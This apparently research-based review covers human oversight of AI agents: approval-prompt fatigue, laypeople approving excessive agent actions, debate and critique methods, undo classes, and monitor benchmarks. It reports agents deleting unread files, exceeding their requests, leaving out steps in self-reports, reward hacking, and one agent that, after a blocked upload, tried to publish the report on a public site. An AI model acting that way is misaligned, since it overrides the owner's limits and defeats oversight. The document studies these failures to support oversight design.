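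Stopping at the first surprise is a good habit that needs no expertise. But people in this study lost nothing by skipping a recording, whereas the shop owner would still have to tidy her invoices if she stopped.

The supervisors tended to focus on what the agent had selected or opened. Some looked only at the product it had selected and missed the manipulative claims attached to the others. Two inspected only the browser tab it had opened. One approved the agent's choice of bin bags but, after returning to the website, thought they might be too small. A full action log has the same limitation, because it records the pages the agent opened but not the better product on a page it passed over. Thirteen of the 22 supervisors also said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

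### How practitioners say they review

Practitioners differ in how closely they watch an agent while it works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. Most never made a point of following the agent's reasoning while it worked. They put their effort into the plan beforehand and the result afterwards, and used four shortcuts for reviewing the result:

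- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful picture of what it did.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

The earlier evidence shows where the first two can fail. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps on average, and all the silent defects in the Python tasks passed the tests.

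Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most revealing of the four. One developer said they usually had to trust the model when the code used a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Another had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month before. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Both developers had plenty of experience with computing and agents but knew little about the library or language involved, and they trusted the agent most on the work they were least able to check.

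One developer was stricter, reading and approving every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and didn't measure how many errors anyone missed, so we can't tell from them how well these practices work.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent during its work when necessary. While 73% of survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, almost half of the people in the longer interviews described their understanding as partial or absent. The survey answers also conflict somewhat, since 63% of respondents doubted that agents always did what they claimed.

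The survey asked 107 of them about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and actual habits may be worse. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, which could mean that most requests are harmless or that few people read them.

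About 77% of the respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They are right to do so, but this works only if the request makes the action clear. A developer who would check "delete /Invoices/old" before approving it might approve "clean up the workspace" without checking.

### People without a software background

The closest thing to a test with laypeople is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026). Yan recruited American adults through UserTesting, a paid research panel, and excluded software industry workers. The analysis covers 113 people, each of whom supervised an agent through a simulated day of dealing with email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were needed for the tasks and seven went beyond them.

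Everyone saw the same plain-English description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The tools' technical names appeared only if the person opened a "more-info" icon. So neither jargon nor hidden actions could explain much of the result.

One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the excessive ones, so they did not give the same answer every time.

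| Action beyond the request | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 pass to an airport lounge | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Nobody had asked the agent to call the airport, but many people would be glad if it did. Excluding that call, the approval rate for the excessive actions falls from 40% to 32%. The experiment can't show whether people missed that an action went too far or noticed and didn't mind. The day was also fictional, so the actions had no real consequences.

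A second group had help from a model that let eight of the actions through and flagged the other ten for review. Those ten included all seven excessive actions, but people still approved 46% of the excessive actions, slightly more than the group that judged every action. The prompt described the action but didn't explain why the model had flagged it. This suggests that a flag with no reason attached may not help a lay overseer much, even when the monitor catches every excessive action.

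A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, which makes the comparison with the other two less reliable. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, and the people who had written rules felt no more or less so than the others, although they stopped the fewest excessive actions.

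The participants may still have been more comfortable with software than the pensioner whose agent manages her email. They were used to an online research panel, and someone outside the software industry can know a lot about computers. Yan also didn't have programmers supervise the same simulated day, so the results don't show that laypeople do worse than professionals.

### The same actions with more detail

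In the approval test by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw more detail approved fewer violations. All four groups also answered questions about what the actions would do.

| Prompt | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Workload (out of 100) | Error in confidence (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 57% | 27 | 0.210 |
| Description and exact arguments | 68% | 32 | 0.187 |
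| Full log in time order | 77% | 44 | 0.164 |
| Same facts, arranged by effect | 82% | 43 | 0.143 |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated confidence is from the truth. It is 0 for someone who is always certain and right, and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. With more detail, people's confidence matched their accuracy better, the opposite of what happened with Microsoft's checklist.

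The content of the added detail probably explains the difference. The longer prompts included the facts that exposed a violation, such as the origin of a file, while Microsoft's ticks showed the agent's own view of its work. Extra detail can therefore correct an overseer's judgment or falsely reassure her, depending on its source. The reported workload also rose by more than half between the shortest and longest prompts.

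Hossain and colleagues' four groups differed in the prompt they saw. Of all the experimenters, only Dissanayake and colleagues set out to compare volunteers of different skill.

| Study | Readers | Main comparison | Expertise compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology employees in each study | Displays of a trace | None |
| Zhao and colleagues, AgentGUI | 8 volunteers | Two interfaces | None |
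| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Silent and visible defects | Computing (also the subject), and agents |
| Sabouri and colleagues | 16 people | Two spreadsheet agents | None |
| Tang and colleagues, dark patterns | 22 adults | Working alone and supervising | None |
| Yan | 113 people outside the software industry | Three ways to give permission | None |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | Four levels of detail | None |

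No 2026 study appears to have shown the same log at several tiers to groups with different expertise. It is therefore unknown whether a plain-English tier helps laypeople catch risky actions or only makes them feel informed, and whether they would do better with the tier meant for engineers. The workload of that tier might overwhelm them, or they might recognise a name or an amount that the plain-English tier omits for simplicity.

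No one has measured separately how much subject knowledge and computing skill help an overseer. A product team that wants to give the bookkeeper one view and the system administrator another therefore has no measurements to guide it. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give the invoice log at three levels of detail to shop owners, bookkeepers and programmers, and count how many in each group ask what happened to the folder "old".

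## Help for non-expert judges in scalable oversight research

No one has measured which level of detail suits which overseer, but researchers have spent years on the closely related problem of how someone can judge the work of a system that knows more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that could outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The judge in this research is either a person or a weaker model that stands in for one. Researchers usually give the judge a helper, typically another AI model, instead of changing how much of the record the judge sees.

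### The sandwiching design

If nobody can check the system's work, researchers can't tell whether the help made the judge more accurate. Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the model with some kind of help, and the experts then grade the outcome. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

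Bowman and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment. They chose tasks that specialists could do but that non-specialists and the model could not do alone, then let non-specialists chat with the unreliable model. Participants did substantially better with the model than either they or the model did alone. The researchers used an answer key in place of experts, as did most later experiments.

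*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. A non-expert describes a program in everyday language, a model builds it, and an expert who took no part in the work evaluates the result. In the invoice agent example, the shop owner would review the run with a helper. A bookkeeper and a system administrator who had both read the whole log would then decide what she should have caught.

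A sandwiching experiment can show that a kind of help brings non-experts closer to expert judgment on a particular task, but not that the help would still work if the system surpassed the experts too, because nobody could grade the outcome. The method also depends on experts who can't be fooled. A reader commenting under Cotra's post predicts that the most likely failure is a system "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". If such a system fooled the experts as well, researchers would count the deception as a success. This is less of a worry for today's action logs, since an engineer with enough time can usually work out what a deletion did.

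### A single adviser

In consultancy, the simplest kind of help, the judge sees a question with two possible answers, and one adviser argues for one of them. The judge can ask the adviser questions before choosing. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

The judge's own questions are almost the only thing in this arrangement that favours the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses the arrangement as a worst case of the training on human ratings described earlier. But it also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. So is a shop owner who reads her agent's self-report, except that she may not ask any questions.

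### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable advisers argue for opposite answers, and the judge sees both sides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Debate should favour the truth because each adviser has a reason to expose the other's false claims, but only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael and colleagues tested the idea with people in every role. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, but the judge could not. They argued over a question about the story, and the software highlighted any exact quotation so that the judge knew it was genuine. The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. Her score was

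> log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the final probability she gave the correct answer and t is the number of times she continued the session. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. A judge who continued three times and reached 90% on the correct answer would score about −0.30, but one who put 90% on the wrong answer would score below −3.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Their average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so the average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by ignoring the consultant. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, the difference between debates and consultancies disappeared. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and at arguing for wrong answers.

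Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the test on similar stories with a newer model. They had this model write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive.

| Advisers | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
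| GPT-4 (2023) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also found that the judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. This is probably the best argument for debate, because newer models will presumably be more persuasive. The single-adviser result is also a reason to be cautious about self-reports, since they too have only one author.

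The human judges in these two studies were not typical laypeople. They were non-experts only in that they hadn't read the story. Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges; twelve were on a university debating team and six on the research team. Khan and colleagues trained 30 paid annotators and kept the best 21.

In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest adviser withheld the key evidence and the judge failed to extract it. In debates, an opponent could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater didn't use the evidence well, and in 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument. A session could have more than one kind of error.

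### When the judge can read the text

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with AI models, most of them weaker than the advisers, and tested these judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. But consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser is wrong half the time, so they also compared debate with giving the judges no help.

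When the researchers hid a text from the judge, debate usually helped, but every judge did even better when it could read the text itself. When there was no hidden text, debate had little or no advantage. These results are some evidence against putting a helper between the overseer and the log, though a shop owner might not understand a log as well as a model understands an article.

Kenton and colleagues also tested an adviser that argued for the answer it had picked as correct, which is closer to how an agent writes a report. With a single adviser, weak judges tended to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued against it, the judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. With a second model, a shop owner would catch more deletions but also hold up more harmless actions.

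### Written critiques

A critique is a list of faults in a piece of work. The judge sees the critique alongside the work, and researchers hope that checking a fault is easier than finding one. For example, if the critic says that a total leaves out March, the judge only has to check whether March is included.

The evidence on whether AI help improves people's judgements is mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors in code. It outperformed individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than the model alone. Catching more real faults also meant inventing more.

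The reader may also be unable to tell whether a critique is correct. Another model can then respond to the critique, creating a short debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used critiques to train a model on mathematics problems. The model wrote solutions, a critic (the same model in another role) argued against them, and a weaker model judged the result.

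Without the critic, the judge's approval rose during training while the solutions got worse, as described earlier for human raters. With the critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of 150 words or less solved this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault. The researchers mention summaries of coding agents' work as a possible use for their method, but they tested it only on mathematics.

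### Evidence without a verdict

A helper can also collect evidence and leave the conclusion to the judge. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model. Paid raters who were not selected for fact-checking skill decided whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker also judged each sentence repeatedly, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed.

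The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of the raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest gave a better result than either alone:

> 87.7% + (280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 89.3%

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and a model make different mistakes, so they can do better together than either alone.

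The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on those difficult sentences. Raters who saw its search results and selected quotations were more accurate than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. With quotations alone, the combined accuracy of raters and AI on all the sentences rose to 91.3%.

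Another group saw two opposing arguments side by side, in effect a debate with one turn each. This group did no better than people without help, whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the participants may have ignored the arguments.

Quotations no longer made a difference in a later round, when individual raters' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The version with the AI's verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. An overseer who reviews agents every day might also stop benefiting from such help as she improves.

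### What the newer results change

Two newer experiments support the finding that people judge better after a debate than after hearing one adviser (consultancy). In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19, and debate led to higher accuracy in both groups. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence more than debate did (20.0% compared with 9.9%).

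In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known technologies. No text was hidden from them, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. This goes beyond the 2024 results, in which debate had no clear advantage without a hidden text. But accuracy after a debate was still only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

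AI judges benefited less reliably than human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. A smaller gain isn't surprising, because these models knew far more than the human judges to begin with. But the difference makes weaker models a doubtful substitute for people, which is how much debate research uses them.

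*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant new results. In the study, 416 people judged 3,957 items, including plans for household robots and transcripts of agents that might be secretly doing something harmful. People working alone were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0%.

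One study tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet proposed up to three answers with short reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The average result barely changed, but people became much worse at correcting the model. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, they were right 36.7% of the time alone and 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. The figures for Gemini were almost the same. People working alone also recognised 89.7% of unsafe robot plans, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

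Of the material in this research, the agent transcripts are the most like an action log, and help from a model did improve accuracy on them. Individual raters were right on 56.0% of the 106 transcripts alone, 64.8% with Sonnet's help and 68.6% with Gemini's. Sonnet and Gemini scored 68.9% and 71.7% by themselves, so the help narrowed the gap but left raters less accurate than either model.

These comparisons are somewhat uncertain because it is unclear from Shi and colleagues' records whether people were randomly assigned to the groups, and only 11 people judged the robot plans without help. But the result fits what Jain and colleagues found when they showed raters a verdict. Together, the two studies give reason to doubt that a person with an unreliable assistant will usually do better than either alone, although Bowman and colleagues' early success might suggest it.

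Shi and colleagues also explain that dividing a task into smaller questions failed to reveal deception in an earlier study because the questions were about the topic of the conversation, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An overseer reading the invoice log could easily make the same mistake by asking only "Did the agent sort the files?" and "Did it make the spreadsheet?", which both have reassuring answers.

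### From answers to actions

An action log suits debate better than most other subjects because quotations from it are easy to verify. Khan and colleagues stress that their results depend on verified quotations, since a dishonest debater could otherwise make up a different story. The surrounding software produces the log's entries, so a program can check whether a debater has quoted one correctly.

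The other conditions are less favourable. The researchers gave every judge a question with two answers, but the shop owner would have to know that operation 7 was worth debating before she could ask for a debate. Debating every entry would produce too much text to be practical. Khan and colleagues limited each debate to 900 words, so debates on the 12 operations in the invoice log could run to 10,800 words. A coding session of 59 actions, the median in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, could produce up to about 53,000.

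A helper could choose the entries to debate, but then the owner depends on its choice. A critic looking for the most objectionable action might choose well. The researchers in these studies didn't measure that skill, because they chose the questions themselves.

Another problem is that a helper can't always look up the correct answer. Debaters can do so for a question about a story, but only the owner knows whether the shop still uses the accountant the agent emailed. The most useful thing a helper could do is show her that the latest message was from March 2023.

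A debate can also come too late. A judge who picks the wrong answer about a story does no harm and can correct it later, but the invoice agent deleted the folder 14 seconds after it searched for duplicates. A debate that began after the deletion could help the overseer decide whether to restore a backup, but it couldn't prevent the loss.

### A debate over operation 7

Suppose the software stops the agent just before it deletes the folder "old" and asks the owner for permission. One model, the defender, argues that the deletion is safe, and another, the critic, argues that it isn't. Both can read the log up to that point, and the software marks each correct quotation from it.

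The defender begins with operation 6, in which the agent looked for duplicates in the folder and found 39. This sounds like a careful check. The critic replies that the folder contains more than 39 files. The agent found 214 files in operation 1 and moved 148 of them in operation 4, skipping the folder "old". That leaves 66 files, 27 of which aren't on the list of duplicates.

The critic then quotes operation 2, in which the agent couldn't read 27 scans. The defender can fairly object that two equal numbers don't prove the files are the same, and that the scans might be among the 148 files the agent moved. But the agent renamed all 148 by date, supplier and amount in operation 5, so it had presumably read them. It had read 187 files in total, which leaves 39 readable files in "old", the same as the number of possible duplicates. The other 27 files in the folder must be the scans.

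The owner can follow this without knowing what "recursive, bypass trash" means. By doing three subtractions, she learns that the agent is about to delete 27 documents it has never read. The defender could still argue that old scans are clutter and that she asked for a tidy folder. Only she can decide whether that justifies deleting the documents.

If the debate took place after the deletion, the defender could claim that copies of all 66 files existed elsewhere. The judge couldn't open the originals to compare them with the copies, and the software couldn't verify the claim because the log contains no entry about copies.

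A weak critic would also make the debate go badly. The critic could complain that the agent had created too many folders, or object to the deletion without noticing the numbers. The defender's point about the 39 duplicates would then sound more convincing. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, another 2026 study found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

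### An opponent or a neutral summary

The main reason to give a lay overseer a critic who argues against the agent, instead of a neutral summary, is that the agent may leave things out. An overseer who reads only "Cleared out old duplicates" can't ask about 27 scans she has never heard of. Withheld evidence was also the most common cause of mistakes in Michael and colleagues' consultancies. A critic has a reason to look for whatever the agent left out, and the overseer needs to check only the entries the critic quotes.

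A neutral summariser has no such reason to mention the scans, and could honestly leave them out because most of the run was about sorting files. The results with advisers who chose their own answers also support using a critic, because weak judges noticed far more wrong answers when somebody argued against those answers.

The critic may make the same mistakes as the agent. If both run on the same model, both may treat a matching supplier and amount as proof of a duplicate. Using a different company's model would help less than one might hope. Shi and colleagues measured how far mistakes overlap on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical mistakes. Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a model and a group of people. Choosing the correct answer whenever either model gave it would have reached 74.9% accuracy. Doing the same with one model and the people would have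 reached 78% to 79%.

Carro and colleagues found a related problem when AI judges discussed a debate among themselves. In panels of three copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 18.7% and 25.8%, although with three judges that reversal may be due to chance. Adding more copies of one model is therefore a poor way to protect against its errors.

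Some arguments are also too long to check. The invoice debate depended on three subtractions, but an agent that works for hours may take thousands of actions. A dishonest or mistaken defender could give a long chain of plausible steps, and the critic might know that the conclusion was wrong without being able to show which step failed. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. A word limit prevents the critic from winning by length, but it makes such a chain harder to refute. Michael and colleagues hope that judges would at least remain uncertain in such cases, though their own judges were overconfident when they felt nearly sure.

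A persuasive critic can also be wrong. If it is rewarded for objecting, it will object to harmless actions too, and the owner may start approving everything just to get her invoices sorted. As agents improve, the critic may instead fail to get harmful actions stopped. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given difference in ability, but every method worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

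An opponent is therefore most promising when the log shows the danger but the summary omits it, as with the 27 scans. An argument adds little for the accountant's address, because neither debater knows the answer. In that case, the fact-checking results support showing the owner a plain quotation from the log, with no opinion attached, before the email goes out.

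## Designs that keep consequential actions in view

An owner who reads "I sorted your invoices" has no reason to ask for a debate, so the product has to bring the deletion to her attention another way. It can display certain actions every time they occur, tie its reports to evidence, use a monitor to choose what she should check, refer the run to an expert, or combine these designs.

### Actions that stay visible at every tier

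A product can collapse most of a log and still give some actions their own line in every view, even the shortest. These are usually deletions, payments, permission changes and messages to outsiders. If the software writes these lines from the log, the agent can't leave them out.

In *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco recommends showing a plain-language preview before much the same actions, including payments of any amount. This is a designer's advice and is not supported by test results.

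To place a new kind of action, a designer can look at its effect (what it changes), its reversibility and its reach (who besides the principal it affects). Reversibility is easy to misjudge. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a true undo:

- A complete record of the previous state exists.
- The principal can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

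Four operations from the invoice log show how this works.

| Operation | Effect | Can the owner undo it? | Reach | Own line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Rename 148 files | New names | Yes, if the log kept the old names | Owner | No, a count is enough |
| 7. Delete "old" | 66 files gone | No, unless she has a backup | Owner | Yes |
| 10. Open the folder | New permission | She can close it, but not take back what others have seen | Anyone with the link | Yes |
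| 11. Email the link | Message sent | No | An outside firm | Yes |

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. R0 actions only read. R1 requires exact restoration, and R2 allows a limited difference that the principal accepts. R3 is the default for destructive actions within a closed system. R4 includes anything meant to deliver content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message later, and any tool the software doesn't recognise. Treating unknown tools as the worst case is a good rule for a display too, because a new tool then stays visible until somebody classifies it.

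They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use. About 62% were R0 and 21% were R4, so a product could leave most kinds of tool off the list. But the labels are drafts, and classifying tools seems to require judgement. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Toolmakers' own labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive", can't easily replace the draft labels. When converted to the same five classes, they differed from the draft for 118 of 481 tools.

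*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has a finer scale of twelve classes, from reading data to delegating work. Most lists of dangerous actions omit delegation, which includes creating subagents and giving another agent credentials. It probably belongs on those lists, because the second agent can then do things that the first agent's log may not show.

### The same action in a different context

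A fixed list sorts actions by type, but an action's danger often depends on its details. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of an agent uploading code, which is routine if the code goes to the team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one. The software has to look up the destination to tell the two apart.

Earlier steps matter as well, as with report.csv in Hossain and colleagues' example. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that takes some of them into account. Once an agent has read any data, the software requests approval before every action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

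Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. A simple rule that triggers a request before any write would have flagged that action in 18 of the 29 runs. The rule with a memory would have flagged it in all 29, with only nine more requests across 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 instead of 1,895). However, all 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted such visits as ordinary reads, the rule with a memory also flagged the harmful action in only 18 runs.

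Whether an undo is safe depends on what else has changed. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased changes that someone else had made since. A button marked "Undo" would not have warned an overseer about that loss.

A product can instead have a model judge each action. *Magentic-UI* (2025) prompts a model with the history to judge whether the action could be irreversible, affect other people, or involve private data. This can catch risks missing from the list, but it also reintroduces the model's mistakes. A sensible compromise is to always display the actions on the list, such as deletions, and let the model only add others.

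### When people stop reading the prompts

Products often ask permission for an action as well as displaying it, and too many requests cause approval fatigue. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, though they may find a rejected plan unattractive rather than dangerous.

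Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse during a session, since the stakes were low from the start. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make "auto mode" the default. In this mode, an automatic check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, and it blocked 89% of the same commands.

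Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

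*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that most approval prompts in real products are raw commands, which people without technical training typically can't judge. Reading these prompts carefully may not help them much.

The best remedy is to send the owner fewer requests, with more information in each. Under the rule with a memory, a harmless run would produce about 1.6 requests, so an owner with 20 runs a day would still get about 31. A product could reduce this number by asking only about actions that fail one of the conditions for an undo and just displaying the rest. Salerno and colleagues suggest that the prompt should show whether the user can recover from the action.

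Agents are designed to look for another way when an action is refused. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked this. A view should therefore keep refused and failed actions visible when the agent then tries to get the same result another way.

Automatic checks reduce the number of questions, but users may have little say in what gets through. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often let users choose only between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automatic reviewer they can barely control. An always-visible list also helps here because it shows the owner what the reviewer allowed.

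### Reports that point to their evidence

An always-visible line tells the owner that a deletion happened, but not whether the agent had good grounds for it. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a system that compares what an agent treated as settled with what its trace supports. It works in six steps:

1. Software converts the trace into a standard series of steps and separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
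2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that a reader could check one at a time.
3. At each step, a model proposes which requirements the agent now treats as settled, judging by its next action, and which ones the trace supports. It must point to an entry for every proposal.
4. Ordinary code discards proposals with missing or unsuitable pointers.
5. Code gives each requirement a label.
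6. A model turns the labelled report into prose and may use only what the report contains.

The label depends on three yes-or-no answers, so there are eight combinations.

| Agent treats it as settled | Agent's own text supports it | Tool results support it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
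| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The system treats the first four as consistent and the last four as mismatches. Suppose the shop owner had asked her agent to remove duplicates, and one requirement was that every deleted file be a duplicate. The agent deleted all 66 files, so it treated the requirement as settled, but its search had found only 39 possible matches. If nothing else in the trace supported the deletion, the label would be "ungrounded".

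Vineis and colleagues ran the system on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. For 32 of the traces, a person wrote a reference report directly from the record. The system's reports matched 81.6% of the reference entries on average. When the same model filled in the same form in a single attempt, it matched 6.1%. One wrong detail made a whole entry count as an error, so the 6.1% doesn't mean that 94% of the statements were false. Still, the large gap suggests that the system's accuracy comes mostly from the separate steps and the checks by ordinary code.

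Human raters also judged 12 of the 26 summaries that a model wrote directly from the trace to be unfaithful to it, but none of the 32 from the full system. A model acting as a judge approved the overall quality of 83% of the direct summaries, while people approved 22%. A company that uses a model to check its agents' summaries could therefore greatly overestimate their quality.

The system has two weaknesses that matter for risky actions. First, it derives its requirements from the user's goal. The owner in the original example asked only for tidy invoices, so no requirement covers the open sharing link. The link would appear in the list of steps but might never get a warning label. Second, the system accepts the agent's own words as support. If the agent had written "the other 27 files are duplicates too" before deleting them, the label would probably be "self grounded", which counts as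 consistent. A product for overseers should count only what the tools returned as support. The evaluation covered only question answering, where agents rarely delete or send anything.

Readers may trust such a report too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people judged text to be accurate merely because it had citations, and the green ticks in Microsoft's checklist seem to have had a similar effect. A safer display would leave supported claims unmarked, highlight unsupported ones and quote the entry instead of using a symbol. Nobody appears to have tested this display with lay overseers.

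In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned finished runs into diagrams of the agent's steps and gave them to 20 regular users of agents. The diagrams helped people find errors, but checking succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. Providing a single link for each claim may discourage people from making that comparison.

### Monitors that choose what to check

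Someone still has to decide which of the claims and actions deserve attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well models can do this for software projects. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

- In **SpecGAP**, the researchers delete requirements from a program's specification. The monitor must find important behaviour in the program that the shortened document no longer covers, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
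- In **SilentSwap**, they make five changes to a program that contradict its specification but pass the existing tests. The monitor must find them.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and must name the decision that the user should have checked.

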